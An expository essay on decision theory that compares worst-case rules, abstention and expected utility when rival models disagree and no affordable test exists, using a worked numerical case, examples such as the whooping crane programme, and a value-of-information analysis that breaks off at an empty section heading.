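# Worst-case planning and abstention when no affordable experiment can settle a disagreement between models

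## The decision problem and a worked case

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its actions will bring about. In the simplest problems, the agent can attach a probability to every outcome and pick the action with the best average result. The choice is harder when the agent has several models of how the world works, the models imply different best actions, much depends on which model is right, and any test that could tell them apart costs more than it is worth or risks causing the harm the agent wants to avoid. Central banks, wildlife managers and artificial agents acting on people's behalf all face this problem.

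Such an agent can respond cautiously in two ways. It can plan for the worst case among the models it still takes seriously, an approach that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald around 1950, or it can decline to take the contested action. Either way, it gives up some benefit if the danger turns out not to be real, so it also needs a rule for when to stop being cautious.

### Models, policies and ways of holding back

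In 2001 conservationists began using captive-bred whooping cranes to found a new migratory population in eastern North America. Young birds followed ultralight aircraft from Wisconsin to Florida, where they were released, and the survivors flew back north on their own in spring. The adults survived well but rarely raised young. Of 41 nests with eggs up to spring 2009, three hatched chicks and one of those produced a fledgling. Runge, Converse and Lyons (2011), in *Which uncertainty?*, describe how the refuge manager and a panel of experts tackled the failure. The panel settled on eight hypotheses about its cause and predicted what each management strategy would achieve under each one.

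A *candidate model* is one of the agent's rival hypotheses about how states and actions lead to later states, together with its predictions. Candidate models may differ in their whole structure or only in the value of one number. *Monetary Policy Analysis with Potentially Misspecified Models* (Del Negro and Schorfheide, 2005) calls this distinction somewhat artificial, since a large enough set of parameters can represent any difference in structure.

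A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For example, the Taylor rule in monetary economics specifies the interest rate a central bank should set for any given inflation and output.

The *posterior probability* of a model is the probability that the agent gives it after the evidence so far. Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the product of two terms:

P(model | data) ∝ P(data | model) × P(model)

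The last term is the prior, the model's probability before the data came in. Suppose a model starts at 4 per cent against a single rival, and the agent then observes something half as probable under that model as under the rival. The odds fall from 4:96 to 2:96, and the posterior probability is about 2 per cent. The crane experts set their priors by each spreading 40 points over the eight hypotheses. Brock, Durlauf and West (2004), in *Model Uncertainty and Policy Evaluation*, report that most economists who average over models give each one the same prior, and that very little work exists on how to do better. The choice of prior matters a lot when nobody can afford to collect more evidence, but it hardly matters when data are plentiful, because the evidence then outweighs the prior.

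An agent that plans for the worst case cannot consider every model, so it keeps a *credible set* of the models it still takes seriously for this purpose. To be included, a model must meet a *credibility cut-off*. A harmful model at 4 per cent has no influence on the plan if the cut-off is 5 per cent, but may determine the whole plan if the cut-off is 1 per cent.

*Abstention* means declining to take the contested action, whether by doing nothing, carrying on as before or handing the choice to someone else. *AgentAbstain* (2026), an evaluation of software agents built on language models, similarly counts an agent as abstaining if it refuses, asks for clarification or otherwise withholds a critical action. An agent that carries on as before is using a *fallback policy*, a known way of proceeding whose results it trusts more than those of the new policy. Those results may still be poor, as with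 the cranes, where carrying on as before meant continuing an approach that had produced one fledgling.

### When a disagreement between models matters

Most disagreements between models do not create this problem. It arises only when different actions are best under different models, the difference matters, and there is no *affordable experiment*, meaning a test that improves the later decision by enough to outweigh the resources it uses and any harm it does.

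Runge and colleagues give a similar list for the opposite case, the uncertainties that a manager should spend money to reduce. Such an uncertainty must affect which action is preferable, since otherwise resolving it would not change what the manager does, and monitoring must be able to reduce it. They also recognize that a manager may lack the monitoring ability or the resources to reduce an uncertainty much, even when resolving it would be valuable. Their method sets aside this last case, which is the one considered here.

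The condition that the difference must matter is easy to overlook. Brock and colleagues distinguish action dispersion, which is how far the best policy varies from model to model, from outcome dispersion, which is how far the resulting losses vary. Models can favour visibly different policies that perform almost equally well whichever model is true, and then the agent can pick any of them. The difference did matter in one of their results on interest rates. Within one class of models, they compared a rule tuned to the most probable model with the Taylor rule. The tuned rule did systematically better, except in a set of models with little posterior probability, where it made the economy unstable.

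The opposite case, a large disagreement that doesn't affect the decision, arose early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 modelling groups, which supplied 17 models, to project four ways of reopening workplaces in a US county of about 100,000 people. Projections of total infections under immediate full reopening ranged widely, but full reopening had the most infections in every model. In the combined projection, the median was 48,100 infections with full reopening and 8,527 with workplaces closed for six months. An official who cared only about infections could therefore decide whether to reopen immediately without finding out which model was right.

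But that comfort depends on the objective. The ranking by days of closure ran the other way, from 184 days under full closure to none under immediate reopening, and no intermediate option did well on both infections and days of closure. An official who weighs infections against closed workplaces has to know how many infections each extra day of closure prevents. The models disagreed on magnitudes, so a disagreement that was harmless for one goal could matter once a second goal was added.

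### The worked case

The rest of the analysis uses a case small enough to compute by hand. An agent has two candidate models. The action is benign under model A and harmful under model B, and the agent gives B probability *p* and A probability 1 − *p*. It can act, take a hedged version of the action that gains less and risks less, or abstain. Payoffs are in arbitrary units, with the fallback set to zero.

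| Option | Payoff under A | Payoff under B | Expected value | *p* = 0.04 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −90 | 10 − 100*p* | 6 | −10 | −40 |
| Hedge | +3 | −5 | 3 − 8*p* | 2.68 | 1.4 | −1 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weighting each payoff by the probability of its model gives an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p*, or 10 − 100*p*, for acting and 3(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or 3 − 8*p*, for hedging. Each expected value is a straight line in *p*, and the best choice changes where two lines cross, at what decision analysts call a break-even probability. Runge (2020), in *Decision-relevant Uncertainty*, similarly plots the outcomes of two water-quality management practices against the degree of belief that nutrients left over from the past are highly mobile rather than tightly bound.

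All three conditions hold in this case. In the table, acting is best under A and abstaining is best under B. If B is true, acting yields 90 less than abstaining, while if A is true, abstaining yields 10 less than acting. No test is affordable, by stipulation.

Small changes to the numbers would remove the problem. If the payoff from acting were +4 under B, acting would be the best option under both models, and the gap between 10 and 4 would not affect the choice. If the payoff were −1 under B, the best action would still differ between the models, but at *p* = 0.04 few people would worry about the disagreement.

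The row of zeros relies on the factual assumption that the fallback does equally well under both models, which would be false in many real decisions. Setting the fallback's payoff to zero under one model is only a choice of scale.

### Chance, model doubt and an incomplete list

The 4 per cent assigned to model B expresses *doubt about which model is true*, which learning the truth would remove. This differs from *chance within a model*, which would remain even if the agent knew for certain that B was true. For example, the −90 could be an average, with acting under B bringing +10 half the time and −190 the other half. Separately from both kinds of uncertainty, A and B might both be wrong.

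Economists usually call these three things risk, ambiguity and misspecification. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) credits the terms to *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016), and illustrates the step from risk to ambiguity with an urn that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on red involves only risk, because it wins with probability one third. A bet on black also involves ambiguity, because its probability of winning could be anywhere from zero to two thirds.

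People often prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both preferences, because the first implies that it is below one third and the second implies that it is above. People have long disputed whether these preferences are a mistake. Either way, people who hold them treat doubt about the urn's contents differently from chance in the draw, and an agent that combines all its uncertainty into one value of *p* cannot do that.

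The urn is still an easy example, as Formenti points out, because anyone who looks at it can list every possible mix. Decisions about war, health or the economy come with no such list. It is nevertheless common to assume that the true model is among those the decision maker has written down. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, trace this assumption to Wald and say it is often questionable. Brock and colleagues make it explicitly when they interpret their results.

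Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues drop it. Their decision maker has a set Q of models with some scientific backing but fears that none is correct, and scores an option *f* by

V(*f*) = min over all *r* of { expected utility of *f* under *r* + min over *q* in Q of c(*r*, *q*) }

Here *r* ranges over every probability distribution, listed or not, and c is a penalty that is zero for a listed model and positive for any other. The decision maker therefore considers unlisted models too, but discounts the bad results they predict more heavily the farther they are from the nearest listed model. If the penalty is infinite for every unlisted model, the formula becomes *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case result across the listed models.

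Suppose that in the worked case there is also an unlisted model C, under which abstaining leads to −50, and that the penalty for C is 30. If A, B and C are the only models considered, the score of abstaining drops from 0 to −20. Abstaining looked perfectly safe only because neither A nor B predicted a bad outcome from it.

An agent can plan for only a limited range of model errors. Hansen and Marinacci warn that if the set of possible errors is too large, little of value can be said about the decision. Without a limit, which the mathematics does not supply, every option, including inaction, is disastrous under some conceivable model. Del Negro and Schorfheide likewise see constraining the model set and bounding the worst case as a key difficulty of worst-case rules.

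### Why trial and error fails when the loss is irreversible

People usually settle disagreements about what works by trying things and stopping when they go wrong. This method depends on being able to stop. We can extend the worked case at *p* = 0.2 by having the agent choose ten times in a row. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that the payoffs are exactly those in the table and that one full action reveals the true model.

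If the harm is reversible, the agent acts once and observes the result. Under A, it keeps acting and collects 100 over the ten rounds. Under B, it loses 90 and abstains from then on. The expected total is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 90 = 62, even though a single action has an expected value of −10. Trying is worthwhile because the agent can use what it learns in the first round to decide whether to act in the other nine.

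If the harm is irreversible, the first action under B causes a loss of 90 in each of the ten rounds, whatever the agent does afterwards. The expected total becomes 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 900, or −100, which is ten times the value of a single action. The agent still learns which model is true, but too late to act on it, so the information does not raise the expected total.

*AgentAbstain* makes the same observation about software agents, which see only part of their environment and may discover the reason to hold back only while already using their tools. Critical actions are often irreversible, and a verbal correction afterwards does not undo them.

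Irreversibility prevents the agent from acting first and finding out later, so it has to decide using the probabilities and payoffs it already has. Irreversibility alone does not prove that the agent should abstain. At *p* = 0.04, the same expected-value calculation gives 0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × 900 = +60.

### The available responses

*Acting on the best guess* can mean choosing the best option under the most probable model, or averaging over the models and choosing the option with the highest expected value. At *p* = 0.04, both rules favor acting. At *p* = 0.2, the first still favors acting because A is by far the most probable model, but the second does not, because acting has an expected value of −10. Picking A alone ignores the column that contains the −90. Brock and colleagues describe picking a single model as equivalent to giving it a posterior probability of 1, and warn that this can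 lead to very misleading assessments of a policy.

*Hedging* cuts the possible loss from 90 to 5. At *p* = 0.04, its expected value is 3.32 lower than that of acting. Some problems allow no hedge because the action has no half-strength version.

*Abstaining* lowers expected value by 6 at *p* = 0.04 and removes the loss under both listed models. It is therefore the maximin choice here. The minimax regret choice, which depends on how far each option falls short of the best one in each model, can be the hedge instead.

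*Testing* is the remaining response, and the problem excludes it only because the available tests are too expensive or risky for the decision at stake. It would become an option again if a cheaper or safer test were available, or if the stakes were higher, because a test is worth more when it informs a more important decision.

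## Arguments for and against deciding by the worst case

Whether the agent in the worked case should act, hedge or abstain depends on its choice rule. Decision theorists have proposed at least six relevant rules, which differ mainly in how much the agent must know about the probabilities of its candidate models.

### Six choice rules

Expected utility, the averaging rule from the worked case, requires the most knowledge because the agent must assign each model a probability. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that an agent whose preferences meet a short list of conditions, called axioms, chooses as if it had such probabilities.

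Maximin requires only a list of models. Wald made a modest case for it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, quote him as calling maximin generally reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know the prior. Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, which also doesn't use probabilities. The agent works out how far each option falls short of the best option under each model, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

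Gilboa and Schmeidler's own rule, *maxmin expected utility*, lies between these extremes. The agent has a set C of priors instead of a single one, and scores an option *f* by its expected utility under the least favourable prior:

J(*f*) = min over *P* in C of E_P[*u*(*f*)]

Here *u* measures how much the agent values each outcome. In the worked case a prior is a value of *p*, so C might contain every value from 1 to 8 per cent. The rule is the same as expected utility if C contains a single value, and the same as maximin over models A and B if C runs from 0 to 100 per cent.

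The *smooth ambiguity model*, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, goes back to one probability for each model but gives extra weight to models under which the option does badly:

S(*f*) = sum over models *m* of P(*m*) × φ(expected utility of *f* under *m*)

Because φ rises more and more slowly, a loss under one model lowers the score by more than an equal gain under an equally probable model raises it. If φ is a straight line, losses get no extra weight and the agent maximizes expected utility.

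Truman Bewley's 1986 rule also uses a set of priors, but it ranks one option above another only if the first has higher expected utility under every prior. Some pairs of options are therefore unranked. If no alternative ranks above the status quo, the agent keeps the status quo.

### What the agent gives up under each rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler motivate their rule with an Ellsberg experiment involving two urns of 100 balls each. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, while urn B holds black and red balls in unknown proportions. A person can win $100 by betting correctly on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. People typically don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A.

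This preference violates the *independence axiom*, which expected utility requires. The axiom implies that someone who is indifferent between two options is also indifferent between either option and a coin toss that picks one of them. Someone indifferent between betting on black and betting on red from urn B should therefore be equally happy to let a fair coin choose the colour. But that bet wins with probability one half whatever urn B contains, so it is as good as a bet on urn A, and the person should be indifferent between the urns.

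Gilboa and Schmeidler object that independence ignores hedging. The coin protects the person against a bad mix in urn B, which neither colour does alone. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace the axiom with two weaker conditions. *Certainty-independence* requires only that the ranking of two options never reverses when both are mixed with the same constant option, one that gives the same outcome in every state. *Uncertainty aversion* requires that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either. In their 1989 paper, they proved that an agent satisfies these two conditions and three standard ones exactly when it maximises its minimum expected utility over some set C.

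So an agent can choose by the worst case and still have orderly preferences. But the theorem doesn't help the agent choose the credible set, C, because the proof constructs C from preferences the agent already has. The agent needs another way to decide whether C should include a harmful model with a probability of 4 per cent.

The smooth model also violates independence whenever φ is curved. Bewley's rule satisfies independence but gives up completeness, the requirement that the agent can rank any two options. A person who follows Bewley's rule and already holds a bet on either urn A or urn B will keep it, because each bet is better than the other for some possible contents of urn B.

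Under minimax regret the agent gives up a different property, a ranking of two bets that doesn't depend on which other bets are available. With the same urns, suppose the only bets are black from urn A and black from urn B. If urn B is all black, the bet on A falls 50 percentage points short of the best available chance of winning, and if urn B is all red, the bet on B falls short by the same amount. The agent is therefore indifferent. Suppose the two bets on red then become available. If urn B is all red, red from B wins for certain, so black from B falls short by 100 points, while black from A still falls short by at most 50. The agent now strictly prefers black from A to black from B.

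Machina and Siniscalchi's (2013) survey describes ambiguity aversion as ubiquitous in the real world. But in some experiments with losses instead of gains, most people prefer the urn with unknown odds. These results make it harder to defend caution about possible harm by pointing to how people behave, so the case for caution has to rest on whether the rules are reasonable.

### The rules applied to the worked case

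The table shows how the three options in the worked case score under the three simplest rules. The last two columns recalculate two of the scores, assuming that abstaining brings a loss of 8 under both models instead of 0.

| Option | Expected value at *p* = 0.04 | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Worst payoff if abstaining costs 8 | Largest regret if abstaining costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
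| Act | 6 | −90 | 90 | −90 | 85 |
| Hedge | 2.68 | −5 | 7 | −5 | 7 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 10 | −8 | 18 |

When abstaining carries no penalty, an agent that maximises expected utility acts, a maximin agent abstains and a minimax-regret agent hedges. Abstaining forgoes 10 if A is true, while hedging is never more than 7 worse than the best option. An agent that can randomise could lower its largest expected regret from 7 to about 6.85 by hedging with probability 90/92 and acting otherwise. It would then have about a 2 per cent chance of taking the dangerous action, which few people would accept for so small an improvement.

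A maximin agent abstains only while abstaining has the best worst case. In this example, the agent switches to hedging once abstaining loses more than 5, which is the most the hedge can lose. So when abstaining loses 8, the agent hedges. Without a hedge, it would keep abstaining until the loss from abstaining reached 90.

Bewley's rule and maximin can also lead to different choices. Suppose abstaining is the status quo and has a payoff of −8 under A and −4 under B. A maximin agent hedges, since its worst payoff is then −5 instead of −8. An agent that follows Bewley's rule and considers every value of *p* possible keeps abstaining, because hedging would be worse by 1 if B were true. Keeping to the status quo in this way can be dangerous. If the contested action is already under way, the agent continues it, because stopping would be worse if A were true. Bewley's rule therefore leads to caution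 only if the status quo is safe.

Under maxmin expected utility, an agent that puts *p* between 1 and 8 per cent hedges, because the lowest expected values are 2 for acting, 2.36 for hedging and 0 for abstaining. No option improves as *p* rises, so the choice depends only on the top of the range of priors. The agent acts if the top is below about 7.6 per cent, hedges if it is between 7.6 and 37.5 per cent, and abstains if it is higher. An expected-utility agent whose single estimate of *p* equalled the top of the range would choose the same way. An observer who saw only this decision could not tell a worst-case agent from a pessimistic Bayesian (someone who puts a single probability on everything and updates it by Bayes' rule).

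The smooth model can lead to any of the three choices at *p* = 0.04. With φ(*x*) = −e^(−α*x*), where a larger α means stronger aversion to doubt about which model is right, the agent acts if α is below about 0.012, hedges if α is between about 0.012 and 0.61, and abstains if α is higher. Hedging is best over a wide range of α because it removes most of the loss under B and still gains something under A.

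### Letting an improbable model decide

The best-known objection to maximin is that it lets a very unlikely possibility settle the choice. Harsanyi (1975) raised this objection in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, against the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to derive principles of justice. In Harsanyi's example, someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst result of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so a maximin agent must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi says, nobody following maximin could cross a street or drive over a bridge.

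Harsanyi objects that maximin lacks continuity. He argues that it is irrational to make one's behaviour depend wholly on an unlikely misfortune, however small its probability. In the worked case, acting has an expected value of 9.9999 when *p* is one in a million, yet a maximin agent that still lists model B abstains.

Harsanyi's objection is convincing against taking the worst case over everything that could happen, but it is weaker against maxmin expected utility. Accident records give a fairly precise probability of a crash, so an agent following Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would have a very narrow set of priors for the flight and would take the Chicago job if it was good enough. Harsanyi's traveller is uncertain about what will happen under a model that everyone accepts, whereas the agent in the worked case doesn't know which model is right.

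A credibility cut-off still leaves this difficulty, because a slight change in a model's probability can move the model across the cut-off and change the whole plan. An agent that drops improbable models has in effect accepted Harsanyi's point that probabilities matter, and it then has to justify where it sets the cut-off.

Harsanyi concedes that maximin sometimes gives reasonable results, but only where its choices have about as much expected utility as the best available. Where the two rules lead to very different consequences, he holds that expected utility always gives the reasonable answer. That claim is too strong for the present problem because it requires probabilities reliable enough to judge by. At *p* = 0.04, acting beats abstaining by 6, but at *p* = 0.12 it is worse by 2. An agent that cannot tell which probability is right therefore cannot use expected value to show that abstaining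 is foolish.

Rawls defended maximin only when the probabilities are unreliable, the chooser cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the bad outcomes are intolerable. The probabilities in the worked case may well be unreliable. It is less clear that the agent can do without a gain of 10. An agent that abstains from every contested action will forgo many such gains.

### Reversed plans and refused information

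Another criticism concerns decisions that unfold over time. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that Ellsberg's choices look sensible only because the urn experiments stop after one decision. Their version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn has 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow, and each winning bet pays 10.

Suppose one third of the balls in an urn are black and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown mix. An agent that follows maxmin expected utility, with every possible mix in its set of priors, values a bet that pays 10 on "red or yellow" at 6.67, because that bet wins with probability two thirds whatever the mix. It values the same bet on "black or yellow" at only 3.33, since there may be no yellow balls. Now suppose the agent receives 10 if the ball drawn is yellow, and otherwise learns that it isn't yellow and must choose between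 betting on red and betting on black. It plans to choose red, which amounts to betting on "red or yellow". But once it learns that the ball is not yellow and updates each prior by Bayes' rule, the probability of black ranges from one third to 1 and the probability of red from 0 to two thirds. Black now has the better worst case, so the agent switches to black and ends up with the bet on "black or yellow", which it had ranked lower.

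An agent that doesn't foresee the switch can take a certain loss. In an example from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, the route that gives the agent the information carries a small fee. The agent pays the fee, planning to bet on red, but then switches to "black or yellow". It could have made that same bet without the fee, so it is worse off by that amount whichever color is drawn.

An agent that does foresee the switch will refuse the information even if it is free. Choosing without the information guarantees 6.67, while choosing with it guarantees only 3.33, so the agent would give up as much as 3.33 to avoid it. A worst-case agent may therefore assign negative value to a test that is free and harmless. If it reports that no test is worth running, the reason may be its choice rule rather than the tests available.

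The agent could instead force itself to follow its original plan, but then sunk costs affect its choices. In another of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's examples, the agent can pay a fee in advance to raise the payoff on yellow from 0 to 10. If the fee is 3, it pays and plans to choose red, since 6.67 − 3 is 3.67, more than the 3.33 it would get by not paying and choosing black. If the fee is 4, it doesn't pay and chooses black. So when it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it picks red if it has spent 3 and black if it has spent nothing, even though its beliefs about the ball and the difference between the two bets are the same in both cases.

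Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed updating rules that let an agent keep to its plan. In this example, an agent that has paid the fee discards every prior under which fewer than one ball in six is red. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that nothing the agent has observed justifies discarding those priors if it has paid but keeping them if it has not. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead limit the theory to sets of priors and sequences of information that produce no reversals. That works if the agent first learns whether the ball is black, but not if it first learns whether the ball is yellow.

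Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts these examples but denies that they show the preferences behind them to be irrational. An expected-utility agent has two convenient properties. Its preferences at each point depend only on what can still happen (consequentialism), and it remains willing to carry out the plan it made at the start (dynamic consistency). Together these are equivalent to Savage's version of independence, the sure-thing principle, plus his updating rule. Anyone who wants to allow Ellsberg's choices must therefore weaken at least one of the two properties. Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency and has the agent plan around its own later changes of mind. He agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that an agent that fails to foresee those changes is irrational.

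He also argues that an agent who refuses information does so to gain commitment, not because it dislikes information. If it accepts the information, it will choose later with updated preferences, so it can't commit itself to red. If it could commit in advance, information would never make it worse off, because it could commit to ignoring what it learns. He compares the agent to a smoker who throws away cigarettes to avoid smoking them later. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated this comparison and rejected it. They say a craving is a fact about the smoker's body, while a person can revise a way of modelling uncertainty on finding that it works badly. Siniscalchi replies that a theorist should study the preferences people still have after such reflection, and that some people will keep the preferences they started with.

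Siniscalchi's defence seems right for a person whose attitude to ambiguity is settled. It is weaker for somebody choosing a rule for a central bank or a wildlife agency, because that person can choose one that doesn't produce reversals. The objection applies fully to an agent that acts repeatedly and keeps observing the results, but not to one that makes a single irreversible choice with no further evidence to come, because that agent has no later stage at which to reverse its plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein exclude both minimax regret and Bewley's incomplete preferences from their critique.

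One explanation for why worst-case reasoning feels natural is that, in ordinary life, people who offer bets often know something the other side doesn't, or can influence the odds. Avoiding such bets is sensible, and people carry the habit over to laboratory urns that nobody has rigged. If this is correct, maximin is best suited to cases where someone with opposed interests, such as the seller of a used car, can affect which model is true. A wildlife manager who doesn't know why nests fail faces no such opponent, and needs some other reason to plan as though the worst hypothesis were true, such as the lack of any trustworthy probability.

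### Regret depends on the menu

A minimax-regret agent avoids the extremes of the other rules in the worked case, but adding an option it would not choose can change its choice. Suppose the fourth option is a countermeasure that loses 20 under A and gains 6 under B. The best payoff under B rises from 0 to 6, so the regret of each existing option under B also rises by 6.

| Option | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest regret |
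|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| Hedge | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Abstain | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Countermeasure | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The agent now abstains, although it previously preferred the hedge and does not intend to use the countermeasure. An expected-utility or maximin agent would not switch, because it scores each option only by that option's payoffs.

A defender of minimax regret can reply that how options rank should depend on which others are available. The agent wants to come close to the best it could have done, and a new option can change what that is. This is reasonable when others will judge the agent by what it could have achieved, as when an official has to answer for a missed opportunity. But it also lets whoever lists the options influence the choice, and an agent that overlooks an option may rank the others differently from one that considers it.

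Al-Najjar and Weinstein mention a related oddity, which is that preferences based on regret can depend on consequences that are no longer possible. They add that the problem disappears if the agent actually suffers from regret, because the payoffs can then include it like any other loss. The −90 in the worked case would become a larger loss for someone who expects to feel responsible for it, and that person could then simply maximize expected utility.

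### Whether a prior is always available

Bayesians have a more basic objection to all worst-case rules: they hold that the agent never lacks a prior. They take probabilities to be the agent's own degrees of belief, which it can always find by asking which bets it would accept. The statistician Bruno de Finetti went further and wrote that "probabilities do not exist" outside people's judgements. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that, taken strictly, this leaves an ambiguity-averse agent nothing to be cautious about, because there is no true probability for it to get wrong. They find more sense in the mathematician Émile Borel's definition of the true probability as the one that the best-informed people share, which makes caution appropriate when somebody else may know more.

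Gilboa and Schmeidler start from the opposite premise, suggesting that a person facing urn B has too little information to form a prior and so considers a set of them. This idea had produced a substantial literature by 2011, when Gilboa and Marinacci's *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* surveyed models of beliefs that no single prior can represent. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who criticize this approach, concede in *Rejoinder* (2009) that the Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them.

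This gap matters when the evidence is thin. An agent can always write down a prior, but an arbitrary one may determine the decision without anyone noticing. Suppose the agent in the worked case has no idea which model is right and gives each the same probability. Then *p* is 0.5, and the agent abstains. If it instead listed three variants of model A separately and weighted every model equally, *p* would be 0.25 and it would hedge. With 24 variants of A, *p* would be 0.04 and it would act. The decision changes even though the evidence about B is the same in all three cases.

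Averaging expert opinion can hide a disagreement in a similar way. If one expert puts *p* at 1 per cent and another at 15 per cent, the average is 8 per cent, and an expected-utility agent hedges. The average doesn't show that the first expert expects a gain of 9 from acting while the second expects a loss of 5. An agent that reports the whole range shows that the experts disagree about whether acting does any good.

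However, a set of priors can also be criticised as arbitrary. Under maxmin expected utility, the choice in this case depends only on the top of the range. If one expert named 40 per cent instead of 15, the agent would abstain instead of hedging, no matter how many experts disagreed with that figure or how good their reasons were. A Bayesian can also be open about the dispute. She can report that acting is best if *p* is below 7.6 per cent, hedging between 7.6 and 37.5 per cent, and abstaining above that, and leave the experts to argue about where *p* lies. If all their estimates fall within the same interval, expected utility and maxmin expected utility lead to the same decision.

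## Calculating whether an experiment can separate the models and what it is worth

The worked case assumed that no test was affordable. An agent facing a real decision has to check this by calculating how much a test would improve the decision and how many observations the test would need.

### Pricing a test by the decisions it changes

The *value of information* is the expected payoff of the best plan that uses a test, minus the expected payoff of the best choice without it. The cost of the test is subtracted afterwards.

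At *p* = 0.04, an agent without a test acts and expects 6. With a perfect test, it would act under A and abstain under B, and would expect 0.96 × 10 = 9.6. Perfect information is therefore worth 9.6 − 6 = 3.6 to this agent, and no real test can be worth more.

Now suppose the test errs 20 per cent of the time under either model. A warning is either a correct detection of B (probability 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032) or a false alarm under A (0.96 × 0.2 = 0.192), so six in seven warnings are false alarms.

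| Result | Probability | Probability of B afterwards | Best option | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.224 | 0.143 | Hedge | 1.857 |
| No warning | 0.776 | 0.010 | Act | 8.969 |

Weighting the two payoffs by their probabilities gives 7.376, so the test is worth 1.376. A price of 2 is too high, even though it is well below the ceiling of 3.6 and the test is right four times in five. The test would be worth more than 2 only if it were wrong less than about 14 per cent of the time.

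A test has value only if some result would change what the agent does. If this test erred more than about 34 per cent of the time, a warning would leave the probability of B below 7.6 per cent, the level above which hedging is better than acting. The agent would then act whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing.

The value of a test also depends on *p*, the probability the agent initially gives to B, and is highest when the agent is close to changing its decision. A perfect test is worth 90*p* while acting is the best option, so its value rises to about 6.85 at the break-even probability of 7.6 per cent. It then falls, slowly at first, and reaches zero when the agent is sure of B.

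Suppose instead that a perfect test has a 50 per cent chance of causing the whole loss of 90 if B is true. At *p* = 0.04 the test does expected harm of 1.8 but still has a net value of 1.8, because without it the agent would have acted and been certain to suffer the loss under B. At *p* = 0.5 the agent would have abstained without the test, which is then worth 5 before subtracting its expected harm of 22.5. Whether a dangerous test is worth running can therefore depend on whether the agent would otherwise act or abstain.

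### How the affordable price depends on the choice rule

These prices are for an agent that maximises expected utility. The table adds three others: an agent that follows maxmin expected utility with *p* anywhere from 1 to 8 per cent, a maximin agent, and a minimax-regret agent that does not randomise. Each evaluates its whole plan before seeing the experiment's result.

| Error rate under either model | Expected utility, *p* = 0.04 | Maxmin expected utility, *p* from 0.01 to 0.08 | Maximin | Minimax regret |
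|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.60 | 6.84 | 0 | 7.00 |
| 5% | 2.94 | 6.02 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 2.39 | 5.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.38 | 3.79 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 1.14 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for maximin follow from a definition that *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) takes from earlier work by Çelen. In that definition, an experiment's score is the best plan's expected payoff under the least favourable prior. With a perfect test, the maximin agent's plan yields 10 under A and 0 under B, so its worst result is 0, which abstaining guarantees without a test.

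Information can still be worth something to a maximin agent. In the earlier variant where abstaining yields −8 under A and −4 under B, the agent's worst payoff without a test is −5. A perfect test would let it act under A and abstain under B, which raises its worst payoff to −4, so the test is worth up to 1. The test is worth nothing in the original case because the agent already does the best it can under the worst model.

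The agent with a range of priors pays more than the expected-utility agent because it plans as if *p* were 8 per cent, close to the break-even point. More caution can also lower the price. If the top of the agent's range rose towards 100 per cent, the price would fall to zero and the agent would behave like the maximin agent.

Without a test, a minimax-regret agent hedges and risks a regret of 7. A perfect test removes that regret, so the agent will pay up to 7 for it. (If it could randomise, it could reduce its largest expected regret to 6.85 without a test, and would pay no more than that.) But it will pay nothing for the test with a 20 per cent error rate, because to gain from a test it must act when there is no warning, and under B that plan brings a regret of at least 0.2 × 90 = 18. The test is useful only if its error rate is below about 7.8 per cent.

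At a price of 2, then, only the agent with the range of priors would buy the test that errs 20 per cent of the time. Whether an affordable experiment exists depends partly on the agent's decision rule, so a committee that reports that none exists ought to say which rule it used.

The earlier examples in which worst-case agents refused free information depended on the agents departing from their plans after seeing the result. In this table, the agent with a range of priors would keep to its plan. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that expected-utility agents never value a test less than a noisier version of it. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) proves that this ordering also holds for an agent that applies the worst case after seeing the data, provided its set of priors has the structure named in the title. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) considers a maxmin agent that sees the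 full distribution of a test's results and keeps only the beliefs consistent with it. This agent also values a test at least as much as a noisier version of it, and can rank some pairs of tests that Blackwell's criterion leaves unranked. Whether a worst-case agent will accept free information therefore depends on which priors it holds and how it updates them.

### How many observations separate two models

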